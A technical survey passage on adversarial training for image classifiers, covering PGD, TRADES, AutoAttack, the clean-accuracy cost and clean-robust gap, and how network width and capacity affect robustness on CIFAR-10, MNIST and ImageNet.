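# Model capacity and overparameterization in the trade-off between clean and robust accuracy

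## What is the robustness–accuracy gap, and what counts as capacity?

An image classifier is a program, today almost always a neural network, that assigns a picture to one of a fixed set of classes. An attacker can make the network misclassify a picture it had classified correctly by changing the pixels by amounts too small for a person to notice. Researchers call the altered picture an adversarial example. The most common remedy is adversarial training, which trains the network on such pictures. It works up to a point, but the network makes more mistakes on ordinary pictures than it would after ordinary training, and its accuracy under attack stays far below its accuracy on ordinary pictures. One long-standing explanation for both shortfalls is that the networks are too small.

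### Adversarial training

Adversarial training got its standard form from Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*. Ordinary training looks for weights θ that make the average loss L small, where L is high when the network gives the correct label y of a picture x a low probability. Adversarial training lets an attacker move first:

min over θ of E [ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

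Here E is the average over pictures and their labels, δ is a perturbation, and S is the set of perturbations the attacker may use. The inner maximization holds the weights fixed and searches for the permitted perturbation that raises the loss most. The outer minimization changes the weights to lower the loss under that perturbation. In practice, for each batch of pictures, the training program attacks the current network and then takes a normal gradient step on the attacked pictures.

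Danskin's theorem justifies this shortcut, because a small step against the gradient at the inner maximum lowers the whole objective. Its conditions do not strictly hold for neural networks, because their loss has kinks and attacks find the worst perturbation only approximately. Mądry and colleagues relied instead on their experiments, in which the adversarial loss fell steadily during training.

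The inner search normally uses projected gradient descent (PGD). It starts from a random point within the permitted set and repeats one update:

x(t+1) = Proj [ x(t) + α · sign(∇L) ]

Each step computes how the loss changes with each pixel, moves every pixel by a small amount α in the direction that raises the loss, and projects the result back into S if it is outside. Mądry and colleagues trained their CIFAR-10 networks with 7 such steps and tested them with 20. CIFAR-10 is a set of small color photographs in ten classes, with 50,000 for training and 10,000 for testing. To check that PGD was not missing much higher losses, they restarted it from 100,000 random points around individual pictures. The final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers.

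Adversarial training takes much more computation than ordinary training because every attack step needs its own pass through the network. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) estimate in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* that one training iteration with a 10-step attack takes nine times as much computation as an ordinary one.

### Measuring robust accuracy

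Robust accuracy depends on how much the attacker may change each image. The usual limit is on the l-infinity norm, the largest change to any single pixel value. RobustBench, the main public leaderboard for robust classifiers, uses 8/255 for CIFAR-10, about 3% of the brightness range, and 4/255 for ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) explain in *RobustBench* that the field chose limits small enough that no permitted change should alter an image's true label. This mostly holds, but in a small test with human viewers, Bartoldson and colleagues estimated that about a tenth of the attacked CIFAR-10 pictures no longer fitted their original label.

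Robust accuracy is the share of test pictures that the network classifies correctly under *every* permitted perturbation. Nobody can compute this exactly for a large network, and the problem is NP-hard even with a single layer. Researchers instead run an attack and measure the share of pictures that the network still classifies correctly. This share is an upper bound on true robust accuracy, because an attack can fail even when an adversarial example exists. If the attack is weak, the estimate can be far too high.

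Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, traced much of this flattery to two features of ordinary PGD. It uses a fixed step size, which someone has to choose well, and it climbs the cross-entropy loss, whose gradient all but vanishes when a network is extremely confident. Their replacement, AutoAttack, runs four attacks with fixed settings:

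- PGD with a self-adjusting step size, on the cross-entropy loss
- the same method on a loss that ignores the scale of the network's scores, aimed at nine wrong classes in turn
- FAB, which looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the decision
- Square Attack, a random search that uses no gradients

AutoAttack counts a picture as robust only if the network classifies it correctly under all four of its attacks. One CIFAR-10 network with 81.30% clean accuracy kept 79.67% under the first attack alone, but only 40.22% under all four. AutoAttack gave lower robust accuracy than originally reported for 48 of 49 published networks, and the drop exceeded 10 points for 13 of them. For adversarially trained networks the drop is usually a few points, but a larger network often gains no more than that. Comparing one network's PGD score with another's AutoAttack score can therefore create or hide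 a gain of that size.

### Two quantities called "the gap"

The wide CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues reached 95.2% clean accuracy after normal training. After adversarial training it reached 87.3% on the same clean pictures and 45.8% under 20-step PGD at a budget of 8/255. Two subtractions follow:

- clean-accuracy cost: 95.2 − 87.3 = 7.9 points
- clean–robust gap: 87.3 − 45.8 = 41.5 points

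Papers use "the robustness–accuracy gap" for two quantities that need not change together. One is the difference in accuracy between two networks on the same images. The other, the clean–robust gap, is the difference between a single network's accuracy with and without an attacker.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a small network has 92% clean accuracy after normal training. After adversarial training, it has 80% clean accuracy and 45% accuracy under attack. A larger network does better on all three measures, with 95%, 88% and 50%. Adversarial training lowers its clean accuracy by 7 points, compared with 12 for the small network. But its clean–robust gap is 38 points instead of 35, because its clean accuracy after adversarial training is 8 points higher and its robust accuracy only 5 points higher. A reader who looked only at this gap would wrongly conclude that the larger size had made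 things worse.

Changing the training loss easily produces the opposite movement in real networks. In *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019) split the robust error into the ordinary error and what they call the boundary error. The boundary error is the share of pictures that the network classifies correctly but that lie within the attacker's reach of a decision boundary, and it equals the clean–robust gap. For the network above, 12.7% ordinary error plus 41.5% boundary error gives 54.2% robust error.

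Their training method, TRADES, has one term for each part:

L(f(x), y) + λ · max over x′ within the budget of L(f(x), f(x′))

The first term asks for the correct label on the clean picture. The second penalizes any change in the network's output when the attacker moves x to x′, whether or not the output was correct to begin with. That makes it a penalty on low perturbation stability, the share of predictions, right or wrong, that hold still within the budget. The weight λ sets the balance. (Notation varies: Zhang and colleagues write this weight as 1/λ, and Bartoldson and colleagues write it as β.)

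Raising λ buys robust accuracy with clean accuracy. When Zhang and colleagues raised it from 0.1 to 5 on a ResNet-18, a small standard network, clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 91.31% to 81.72% and accuracy under PGD rose from 26.53% to 50.64%. The clean–robust gap halved, from about 65 points to 31, while the clean-accuracy cost grew by nearly 10. The same thing happened on the wide network that they used for their main results:

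| Network and training | Clean, normal training | Clean, adversarial training | Robust, 20-step PGD | Clean-accuracy cost | Clean–robust gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide ResNet, Mądry and colleagues | 95.2 | 87.3 | 45.8 | 7.9 | 41.5 |
| WRN-34-10, TRADES, λ = 1, Zhang and colleagues | 95.29 | 88.64 | 49.14 | 6.65 | 39.50 |
| WRN-34-10, TRADES, λ = 6, Zhang and colleagues | 95.29 | 84.92 | 56.61 | 10.37 | 28.31 |

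A small clean–robust gap does not by itself make a classifier good. A classifier that gives every picture the same label has a gap of zero. Zhang and colleagues construct a case in which such a classifier is the best possible under attack. Their points lie on a line, and the label flips at intervals as short as the attacker's reach. A classifier that labels every clean point correctly then fails on every point under attack, while the constant classifier is right half the time with or without an attack. A larger network would not help, because the trade-off comes from the data. The case is artificial, since a permitted move can change the true label, which the usual budgets are supposed to rule out. But it shows that a trade-off can exist without any shortage of capacity.

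The drop in clean accuracy is much the harder of the two quantities to find in the literature, because most papers on robust networks don't report what the same network scores after normal training. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) looked up baselines for 186 robust networks on RobustBench. Where he found a published figure for exactly the same architecture, the mean drop was 7.92 points on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 (41 networks) and 8.52 points on ImageNet at 4/255 (30 networks). Measured against the best normally trained classifier of any design, the mean drops for all the robust networks in those two groups are 12.01 and 17.88 points, but these figures also reflect differences between architectures.

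For 94 of the networks, no exact baseline existed, so Bunzel substituted a related architecture. This affects the largest networks most. The stand-in for WRN-70-16, which has 267 million parameters, was WRN-40-8, which has about 36 million. One robust WRN-70-16, trained against a milder type of perturbation, was even 0.17 points more accurate on clean images than its stand-in. That difference probably reflects the choice of stand-in more than the effect of robustness on clean accuracy.

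### What counts as capacity

Capacity is the size of the set of functions a network could represent with some choice of weights. Nobody can measure this directly for a modern network, so researchers vary quantities they can count: width (the number of channels in each layer), depth (the number of layers) and the total number of parameters.

Much of the work on CIFAR-10 uses wide residual networks, a family whose width and depth are easy to change separately. Zagoruyko and Komodakis (2016) introduced it in *Wide Residual Networks*. A network named WRN-D-W has depth D and width multiplier W. It has three groups of residual blocks, with 16W, 32W and 64W channels, and each block is a pair of convolutional layers with a shortcut around them. With N blocks in each group, the depth is 6N + 4 (*The Impact of Neural Network Overparameterization on Gradient Confusion*, 2019). WRN-34-10, the wide network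 that Mądry and colleagues used, therefore has five blocks per group and 160, 320 and 640 channels.

The parameter count grows linearly with depth and with the square of width. At depth 40, Zagoruyko and Komodakis list 0.6, 2.2, 8.9 and 35.7 million parameters for width multipliers of 1, 2, 4 and 8, so each doubling of width roughly quadruples the total. At a width multiplier of 10, adding one block to each group increases the total by 9.7 million.

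Parameter count alone does not determine how well a network performs. The wide residual networks WRN-40-8 and WRN-28-10 have nearly the same number of parameters, 35.7 and 36.5 million, but their test errors on CIFAR-10 after normal training were 4.66% and 4.17%. The clean-accuracy cost of adversarial training is measured against a normally trained network, whose accuracy also changes with size. At depth 40, normal test error fell from 6.85% to 4.66% as the width multiplier rose from 1 to 8, but the larger WRN-28-12, with 52.5 million parameters, did slightly worse than WRN-28-10. If clean accuracy after adversarial training keeps rising past the size where normal accuracy levels off, the cost shrinks as networks grow.

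Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used in training. It rises with network size, the number of images, the number of passes over them and the number of attack steps. Papers on scaling often plot it as "scale", but it differs from capacity because a small network trained for a long time can use as much compute as a large one trained briefly.

A network is overparameterized when it has more parameters than it needs to fit its training set. As a rough rule, fitting n labelled images takes n parameters. CIFAR-10 has n = 50,000 training images, so WRN-28-10 has about 730 parameters per image, and even the thin WRN-40-1 has about 12. By this rule, almost every network studied in this area is heavily overparameterized.

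Whether a network counts as overparameterized depends on the size of its training set, however. Bartoldson and colleagues trained networks of up to 316 million parameters, and their best model learned from 300 million synthetic images. With a training set of that size, their largest network has about one parameter per image. The task matters as well. Adversarial training requires the right answer throughout a small region around each image, and Mądry and colleagues argued that this takes a more complicated decision boundary and a much larger network. A network may therefore have more than enough parameters to fit the clean images but too few to fit them robustly. The law of robustness is a theorem that attempts to quantify how many parameters are enough, using the Lipschitz constant, the largest ratio of output change to input change.

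### Why the effect of size is hard to isolate

Larger networks usually come with other changes. *Adversarial Training*, a survey by Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), sorts the field's improvements into data, network design and training configuration, and a record-setting network often changes all three at once. A plain ranking can therefore mislead readers about the effect of size. In an early-2021 copy of the CIFAR-10 leaderboard in Croce and colleagues, a WRN-70-16 trained with extra data came first, with 92.23% clean and 66.58% robust accuracy. The deeper WRN-106-16, roughly 50% larger, was trained with only synthetic images added to the standard set and came third, with 88.50% and 64.64%. This doesn't show that depth hurts, since extra data gives a clear advantage on both measures.

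Network size and training set size are entangled partly because scaling them together is good engineering. Bartoldson and colleagues found that, with high-quality synthetic images, the most efficient way to use a growing compute budget is to enlarge the network and the training set at roughly the same rate. Scaling this way changes both, so the resulting curve of accuracy against compute cannot by itself show the effect of network size.

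A cleaner comparison would use networks of several sizes trained on the same data, with the same budget, recipe and test attack, plus a normally trained network of each size to measure the loss in clean accuracy. Few studies do all of this. Even using the same TRADES weight λ for every network can be a problem, because there is evidence that a wider network needs a larger λ to be equally stable. A comparison at one shared λ may then understate what the wider network can do.

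## What did the first experiments on network size and adversarial training show?

Mądry and colleagues gave a geometric reason to expect that a robust classifier needs a larger network. Suppose a straight line separates two classes of points on a sheet of paper. An attacker with an l-infinity budget of ε can move each point anywhere inside a square centered on it, with sides of length 2ε. A robust classifier has to keep each whole square on the correct side of its boundary. The straight line may cut through some of the squares, and the parts on the wrong side consist of adversarial examples. A boundary that goes around all the squares may still exist, but it has to bend, and a small network may not be able to represent it. For a CIFAR-10 picture, the square becomes a box with 3,072 dimensions, one for each pixel value.

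For a linear classifier, which decides between the labels +1 and −1 by the sign of w·x, the condition is short. The worst the attacker can do is shift every coordinate by ε against the sign of its weight. This lowers the score of the correct class by ε times the sum of the absolute weights, written ‖w‖₁. The two requirements are therefore:

- correct on the clean point: y(w·x) > 0
- correct on the whole box: y(w·x) > ε‖w‖₁

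The argument shows only that a robust boundary *can* be more complicated than an ordinary one. Whether this is true of photographs depends on how far apart the classes lie compared with ε, which can't be determined from a drawing. Extra capacity alone also doesn't guarantee higher robust accuracy. A wider network can represent everything a narrower one can, so its lowest possible adversarial loss is no higher, but training may not find the right weights, and weights that work well on the training images may not work well on new ones.

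### Larger networks on ImageNet

Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, had already tested larger networks on ImageNet. They started from Inception v3, a convolutional network, and replaced half the images in each training batch with adversarial versions. For each adversarial image, they chose the maximum pixel change at random, up to 16/255.

They made these images with a single gradient step. The best-known attack of this kind is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which moves every pixel by the full budget in the direction that raises the loss:

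x + ε · sign(∇L)

Kurakin and colleagues mostly used an attack variant that moves the image toward the class with the lowest predicted probability. They first compared the standard network with a deeper one with two additional blocks of layers. The accuracies below are percentages on the 50,000 ImageNet validation images, with a one-step attack at 8/255.

| Network | Clean, normal training | Clean, adversarial training | Under one-step attack | Clean-accuracy cost | Clean–robust gap |
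|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3 | 78.4 | 77.6 | 74.5 | 0.8 | 3.1 |
| With two more blocks | 78.7 | 78.1 | 75.6 | 0.6 | 2.5 |

Kurakin and colleagues concluded that the deeper network gains more robustness from adversarial training and loses less clean accuracy. The robustness claim has some support, because the deeper network was ahead by 0.5 to 1.9 points at every budget they tried. The clean accuracy claim is based on a difference of 0.2 points, or about 100 images. That is roughly the standard sampling error of a single accuracy figure on this test set, and clean accuracy changed by the same amount when they only delayed the adversarial part of training.

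Adding blocks changes a network's design as well as its size, so the researchers ran a more controlled experiment. They multiplied the number of filters in every convolution by a scale factor ρ between 0.5 and 2 and kept everything else the same. The resulting networks had about a quarter to four times the usual number of parameters. At each ρ, they trained one network normally and one adversarially.

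Clean accuracy kept rising with ρ, but more and more slowly. Accuracy under attack could therefore rise just because the network had become better at classifying images. To remove this effect, Kurakin and colleagues measured robustness as the ratio of adversarial accuracy to clean accuracy. A ratio of 1 means the attack does not lower accuracy.

A rising ratio of robust to clean accuracy does not always mean a shrinking gap between the two, though they read it that way. Suppose a small network has 70% clean accuracy and 35% under attack, and a larger one has 80% and 41%. The ratio rises from 0.50 to 0.51, while the gap grows from 35 points to 39. The two measures agree reliably only when the ratio is close to 1 or clean accuracy barely changes.

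Under one-step attacks, the ratio for the adversarially trained networks rose consistently with ρ and approached 1 at twice the usual width. Kurakin and colleagues could not train networks large enough to find where the improvement stopped. (The normally trained networks did best at an intermediate size.) Under iterative attacks, which take many small steps, the ratio also tended to rise, with some exceptions, but stayed well below 1 at every size.

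The one-step results are weak evidence of robustness as researchers measure it today. When Kurakin and colleagues attacked their adversarially trained network of the usual size with the iterative version of the least-likely-class attack, its accuracy at 8/255 was 3.0%, versus 1.8% for a normally trained network. Against another iterative attack, it did slightly worse than the normally trained network, at 23.5% versus 26.4%. The small loss of clean accuracy makes sense, since the training added almost no real robustness. The robust ImageNet networks in Bunzel's later comparison, which had been tested with strong attacks, lost a mean of 8.52 points of clean accuracy.

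Kurakin and colleagues also tried training on iterative attacks, but their networks gained no robustness and lost a significant amount of clean accuracy. They suggested that much larger networks might be necessary. The next year, Mądry and colleagues showed that networks can learn to resist iterative attacks, at least on smaller images.

### Doubling a small network on MNIST

Mądry and colleagues began with MNIST, a set of small grayscale images of handwritten digits. Their smallest network had two convolutional layers, with 2 and 4 filters, and a fully connected layer of 64 units. They repeatedly doubled all three numbers. After four doublings the network had 32 and 64 filters and 1,024 units, the design they used for their main MNIST results. The attacker could change each pixel by up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, much more than the 8/255 (about 0.03) usual for photographs.

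Even the small networks learned to classify the digits under normal training, but the smallest ones gave every image the same label after PGD training. The large network reached 98.8% clean accuracy after PGD training, 0.4 points less than after normal training, and 89.3% accuracy against a PGD attack with 100 steps and 20 random restarts.

The loss function helps to explain the collapse. A network that gives each of the ten digits a probability of 10% has a cross-entropy loss of ln 10, or about 2.3, on every image, attacked or not. A small network that separates the clean digits but not the boxes around them can have a much higher loss on attacked images, because it assigns high probability to wrong digits. If it cannot represent a boundary that avoids these errors, ignoring the image gives a lower adversarial loss. Mądry and colleagues similarly write that the small network has to sacrifice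 clean accuracy to get any robustness.

The strength of the attack matters more for the large network than for a constant classifier, which has the same accuracy under every attack. The large network's accuracy was 93.2% under a single run of 40-step PGD and about 4 points lower under a longer attack with restarts.

A network can also collapse because training goes wrong. In *On the Loss Landscape of Adversarial Training*, Liu, Salzmann and colleagues (2020) proved that for a linear classifier with three or more classes, setting all the weights to zero becomes an optimal solution once the budget is large enough. That collapse is due to a shortage of capacity, because no choice of weights does better. The proof does not extend to deep networks, but in experiments on MNIST and CIFAR-10 they found that a larger budget makes it harder for training to leave the region around the starting weights,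 and some runs ended with a constant classifier. They got better results by raising and lowering the budget in cycles during training, after a warm-up.

The MNIST experiment does not show whether the smallest networks were unable to represent a robust classifier or could represent one that training never found. Larger networks succeeded under the same procedure, but they may also be easier to train, so their success fits both explanations. The network size at which the collapse ends later became a test case for the law of robustness.

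### A ten-times-wider network on CIFAR-10

The most influential early comparison used only two network sizes. Mądry and colleagues took a standard residual network for CIFAR-10 and made its layers ten times wider to get WRN-34-10. The wide network has about 46 million parameters and the standard one roughly half a million, based on counts from Zagoruyko and Komodakis. Mądry and colleagues trained both networks in three ways: normally, on FGSM images, and on images from 7-step PGD. The perturbation budget was 8/255 throughout. In the table, PGD means a 20-step attack.

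| Training | Clean, simple | Clean, wide | FGSM, simple | FGSM, wide | PGD, simple | PGD, wide |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 92.7 | 95.2 | 27.5 | 32.7 | 0.8 | 3.5 |
| FGSM | 87.4 | 90.3 | 90.9 | 95.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| PGD | 79.4 | 87.3 | 51.7 | 56.1 | 43.7 | 45.8 |

For the networks trained on FGSM images, robust accuracy measured with the one-step FGSM attack was badly misleading. Under FGSM, the wide network had 95.1% robust accuracy, which was higher than its accuracy on clean images and 4.2 points above the narrower network's robust accuracy. Under PGD, both networks misclassified every image. Kurakin and colleagues had described the cause a year earlier and called it label leaking. FGSM uses the true label to build the perturbation in such a simple and predictable way that a network can learn to recognize the label from the perturbation.

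The networks trained with PGD give the comparison that later work builds on. As the network went from simple to wide, the three quantities changed as follows:

- clean-accuracy cost: from 92.7 − 79.4 = 13.3 points to 7.9 points
- robust accuracy: from 43.7% to 45.8%
- clean–robust gap: from 79.4 − 43.7 = 35.7 points to 41.5 points

Widening the network reduced the clean accuracy lost to adversarial training by 5.4 percentage points, or about two fifths. This result is the main source of the claim that wider networks lose less clean accuracy. Under adversarial training, clean accuracy rose by 7.9 points with width and robust accuracy by only 2.1, so the gap between them grew by 5.8 points.

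The training losses give more direct evidence for the geometric argument than the accuracies do. After normal training, the average loss on the training images was 0.0036 for the simple network and 0.0037 for the wide one, so the simple network's half a million parameters were plenty to fit the clean images. After PGD training, the loss on the attacked training images was 1.11 for the simple network and 0.022 for the wide one. This means the simple network gave the correct label a probability of roughly a third on a typical attacked image, and the wide one gave it about 98%. At least with this training procedure, the simple network could not fit the boxes around the clean images.

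The wide network fitted its attacked training images almost perfectly, yet under attack it misclassified more than half of the test images, so a lack of capacity to fit the training set is unlikely to be the main reason for those errors. Mądry and colleagues still expected networks with even more capacity to improve the results.

The wide network's 2.1-point gain in robust accuracy was measured with 20-step PGD at a step size of 2/255 (about 0.008), a reasonable attack even by the standards of a few years later. *Do Wider Neural Networks Really Help Adversarial Robustness?* (2020) also used 20 steps, with a step size of 0.007, after finding that the 0.003 common in other papers was less effective. But switching from PGD to AutoAttack usually lowers robust accuracy by a few points, so the gain could grow, shrink or vanish. One small hint that it might shrink is that it was larger, at 2.9 points,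 under the weaker 7-step PGD. The finding that adversarial training reduced clean accuracy less in the wide network doesn't depend on the attack used for evaluation, because clean accuracy is measured without one.

Width helped more against transferred attacks, in which the attacker builds the adversarial images on a separately trained copy of the network. Widening the PGD-trained network raised its accuracy against these attacks from 57.7% to 64.2%. Most of this gain probably comes from higher clean accuracy, because the transferred attack lowered accuracy by a little over 20 points at both widths.

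The experiment comes close to a clean comparison because it includes a normally trained baseline at each size. But two sizes are too few to show the shape of the trend, and Mądry and colleagues do not compare different depths or report how much the results vary between training runs.

*Adversarial Training Versus Weight Decay* (2018) questioned the importance of size by comparing the wide residual network of Mądry and colleagues with a simple four-layer network that had 0.4% as many parameters. The small network, tuned with weight decay (a penalty on large weights), was more robust to medium and large perturbations that change a limited number of pixels by any amount. It was only "competitive" against l-infinity attacks, the small changes to every pixel that Mądry and colleagues had trained their network to resist. The larger network's weakness against large changes to a few pixels therefore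 reflects the choice of training attack more than size. The two networks also differed in training recipe, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of size. Still, a small network with careful tuning may do better than an untuned baseline suggests.

### Trade-off curves for VGG networks

A single pair of accuracies per network hides a choice, because each network could trade some clean accuracy for robust accuracy or the other way around. Deng, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Architecture Selection via the Trade-off Between Accuracy and Robustness*, therefore proposed comparing whole curves. For a given architecture they minimized

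ξ · (adversarial loss) + (1 − ξ) · (clean loss)

for five values of ξ between 0.001 and 0.999. Small values give a network close to an ordinary one, and large values give one close to pure adversarial training. Plotting the clean and adversarial performance of the five networks and joining the points gives an approximate frontier. The ideal frontier would contain every network that no other network of the same architecture beats on both measures.

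They drew such curves on CIFAR-10 for VGG networks, which stack convolutional layers without the shortcuts of a residual network. One set varied the width of VGG-16, and another compared depths of 5, 16 and 19 layers. In both sets, larger networks were more accurate on clean and attacked images. Larger networks also lost more adversarial accuracy for each gain in clean accuracy as they moved toward the clean end of their curves.

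This probably doesn't contradict Mądry and colleagues, who describe the clean accuracy that a network loses when it becomes robust. Deng and colleagues describe the robust accuracy that it loses when it becomes ordinary again. Ordinary networks of any size have little robust accuracy, so a larger network loses more of it because it had more when it was robust.

The results are hard to use quantitatively because Deng and colleagues present the curves as plots with a short verbal summary. They also don't name the attack they used, so readers can't tell whether it was weak. The perturbation budgets were small, at 0.3 in the l2 norm (Euclidean length) and 0.015 in the l-infinity norm, which is about half of 8/255. Larger budgets made the trade-off steeper in their tests, and the effect of width could be different at 8/255.

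VGG-16 and ResNet-50, a residual network, had almost the same best accuracy under attack even though their capacities are very different. Deng and colleagues took this as support for an earlier finding that the type of network matters more for robustness than its size. Comparing networks from different families can therefore hide an effect of size that is clear within one family.

They also analyzed the simplest overparameterized model, a linear regression with more parameters than data points. Infinitely many weight vectors θ then fit the training data exactly, and some of them make arbitrarily large errors on new data. Under an l-infinity attack, the squared error on one point becomes

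(|y − x·θ| + ε‖θ‖₁)²

The attacker adds ε times the sum of the absolute weights to every error, the same term that appears in the condition for a linear classifier. Adversarial training therefore penalizes large values of this sum. Deng and colleagues showed that adversarial training in this setting is equivalent to LASSO, a statistical method that sets many weights to zero. Surplus parameters do no harm here because adversarial training itself limits their use. The proof assumes that the true relationship is exactly linear and free of noise, so it is at most suggestive for deep networks.

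### Simple classifiers that cannot have both

Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness May Be at Odds With Simplicity*, proved that a shortage of capacity can cause a trade-off by itself, which none of these experiments could show. He reasoned that robust classifiers must exist because humans seem to classify images robustly. Machines may fail to find them because robust learning needs more data, more computation, or a more complex classifier. He constructed tasks in which the need for a more complex classifier is provably the reason.

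In his first task, each input has n coordinates, each either +1 or −1. Each coordinate independently matches the label with probability 0.51. The "simple" classifiers are the linear ones, and the attacker may shift every coordinate by up to 1/2.

Each coordinate a classifier uses adds a little information but also lets the attacker shift the total further. A classifier that uses one coordinate is right 51% of the time, with or without an attack, because a shift of 1/2 cannot change the sign of +1 or −1. Adding up three coordinates gives a majority vote and raises clean accuracy to 51.5%, but the attacker can now shift the total by 1.5, which is enough to overturn any vote of two to one. Under attack, the classifier is right only if all three coordinates match the label, which happens 13% of the time. With 10,001 coordinates, clean accuracy is about 98% and accuracy under attack is practically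 zero.

Nakkiran proved a general version for classifiers that add up any subset of the coordinates with equal weights. For each budget there is a constant γ, the same for every n, such that

(error under attack) + (clean error)^γ ≥ 1

If the clean error is close to 0, the error under attack must be close to 1. Random noise of the same size does not harm the equal-weight sum of all the coordinates, because random shifts mostly cancel out. Real networks also resist random noise much better than adversarial perturbations.

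A slightly more complex classifier avoids the trade-off by rounding each coordinate to the nearer of +1 and −1 before adding them up, which undoes the attack. Mądry and colleagues found something similar in their robust MNIST network, whose first layer had learned to threshold the pixels. But rounding works only because each input coordinate takes one of two values, and Nakkiran worried that his example might make robustness look too easy.

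His second task removes this shortcut. One part of the input reveals the label through a tiny signal that an attack can erase. The rest determines the label only through a function that takes exponential time to compute. An ordinary classifier can use the tiny signal and make no errors, but a robust one has to compute the function, which makes it exponentially more complex than the ordinary one.

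No classifier of any size could escape the trade-off in the example of Zhang and colleagues, but in Nakkiran's tasks a classifier that is both accurate and robust exists, and the trade-off arises only because the search is limited to simple classifiers. This result is the theoretical basis for hoping that larger networks will close the gap, though it proves only that such tasks exist. "Simple" means linear in one task and fast to compute in the other, and neither is the same as having few parameters. Nakkiran cites the experiments of Mądry and colleagues as evidence that image classification resembles his tasks.

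Some later evidence on real images partly supports his view. *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks* (2025) reports that adjusting models toward more complex functions tended to make them more robust to four gradient-based attacks, including FGSM and PGD. Adjusting models toward simpler functions could also help against Pixle, an attack that uses only the model's output scores.

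But a large network does not necessarily use its capacity. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020) describes adversarial training of fully connected networks 2,000 units wide on artificial data, where some coordinates separate the two classes simply and others in a more complex way. When the perturbation budget was small, the networks became robust by relying on the simple coordinates alone. When the budget was large enough that a robust classifier had to use both kinds, adversarial training failed much as it had for the tiny networks on MNIST. The wide networks were right 50% of the time, no better than guessing.

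## Do larger networks become robust without adversarial training?

Adversarial training takes a lot of computation, so it would be convenient if large networks resisted attacks after ordinary training. Some early results gave limited support for this. Mądry and colleagues noted that "capacity alone helps" against one-step attacks. After ordinary training, their wide CIFAR-10 network was about 5 percentage points more accurate under FGSM than the narrow one, but it still misclassified nearly every image under PGD.

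Kurakin and colleagues saw a similar gain on ImageNet. After normal training, their deeper version of Inception v3 was 2.8 points more accurate than the standard one under a one-step attack at 8/255. But when they varied only width, the normally trained networks did best at an intermediate size. They suggested that very large networks may begin to overfit in some respect.

Gains of a few points under a one-step attack are hard to interpret. Under such an attack, the normally trained Inception v3 had 27.2% accuracy at a budget of 8/255 but 29.5% at 16/255. True robust accuracy can't rise with the budget, because an attacker with a larger budget can always use a smaller perturbation. The one-step attack must therefore have missed some adversarial examples. The iterative version of the attack reduced the network's accuracy to almost zero.

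Sun, Zhu and Lin (2019) found the same pattern on small images in *Towards Understanding Adversarial Examples Systematically*. They counted only images that a network had classified correctly before the attack, so higher clean accuracy could not explain a gain in robustness. Adding filters to normally trained networks helped against attacks such as FGSM and PGD, but not against the Carlini–Wagner attack, a slower method that works on the network's raw scores. They concluded that extra capacity gives no real robustness.

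### How a vanishing loss makes a wide network look robust

Lee and Chandrakasan (2020), in *Rethinking Empirical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness Using First-Order Attack Methods*, traced much of the apparent advantage of wide networks to the arithmetic of the loss function. A classifier gives each class a score, and the margin m is the score of the correct class minus the highest other score. If only the strongest rival class matters, the cross-entropy loss and its slope are:

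- loss = log(1 + e^(−m))
- slope with respect to m = −1 / (1 + e^m)

The illusion arises in five steps.

1. Once a network classifies all its training images correctly, training can still lower the loss by making the weights larger. Doubling every score changes no prediction anywhere, so it leaves true robustness exactly as it was, but it doubles every margin.
2. The loss and its slope shrink exponentially as the margin grows. At a margin of 7 both are about 0.001. At a margin of 19 they are about 0.000000006.
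3. Computers usually store these numbers with about seven significant digits. At a margin above roughly 17, the probability of the correct class rounds to exactly 1 and the computed loss is exactly 0.
4. PGD under an l-infinity budget uses only the sign of the gradient at each pixel, so a tiny gradient would do no harm if it were accurate. But a gradient computed from a loss of zero is either zero or badly distorted by rounding, and PGD no longer has a useful direction to follow.
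5. The attack ends without changing the predicted class, and the evaluation counts the image as robust.

The measurements fit this account. Lee and Chandrakasan trained a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10 without any penalty on large weights and attacked it with FGSM at 8/255. They then compared the images on which the attack worked with those on which it failed:

| Average over images | Attack succeeded | Attack failed |
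|---|---|---|
| Margin | 7.20 | 18.73 |
| Loss | 0.0643 | 0.0011 |
| Length of the gradient | 2.07 | 0.034 |

Adversarial images built on a separately trained copy of the network lowered the original network's accuracy to 13.22%, while the direct attack lowered it only to 14.04%. An attacker with full access to a network should do at least as well as one without it, so this result is a warning sign that the gradients were misleading.

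A smaller error comes from parts of the network that are not differentiable. ReLU, the usual activation function, outputs zero for negative inputs, so its slope jumps at zero. A perturbation can switch units on or off, so the gradient at the original image describes a slightly different network from the one that processes the attacked image. In one test, an FGSM attack at 8/255 switched 7.7% of the ReLU units. This error usually changed measured accuracy by about a point, though sometimes by much more under FGSM.

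To correct for both problems, Lee and Chandrakasan repeated the attacks with a loss that stays large when the network is confident, and computed gradients using smooth approximations of the non-differentiable parts. Both the ordinary and corrected attacks used the same number of restarts and gradient computations.

Their test of network size used the same small architecture, with four convolutional and two fully connected layers, at relative widths from 1 to 16. The layer sizes they list imply about 137,000 parameters at width 1 and about 35 million at width 16. All the networks had normal training on CIFAR-10 with the same weight decay. Robust accuracy differed between width 1 and width 16 by 10.14 points under ordinary PGD with an l2 budget of 1.0, and by 0.41 points under the corrected attack.

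This was their most extreme case, but they found that other attacks also overestimated the accuracy of wide networks, and that the error grew with width. The next table shows how many points accuracy fell when they corrected only the vanishing loss, for networks trained without weight decay.

| Attack | Width 4 | Width 16 |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM, l-infinity 4/255 | 8.71 | 19.48 |
| PGD, l-infinity 4/255 | 0.87 | 4.51 |
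| PGD, l-infinity 8/255 | 0.24 | 1.20 |
| PGD, l2 1.0 | 3.79 | 19.62 |

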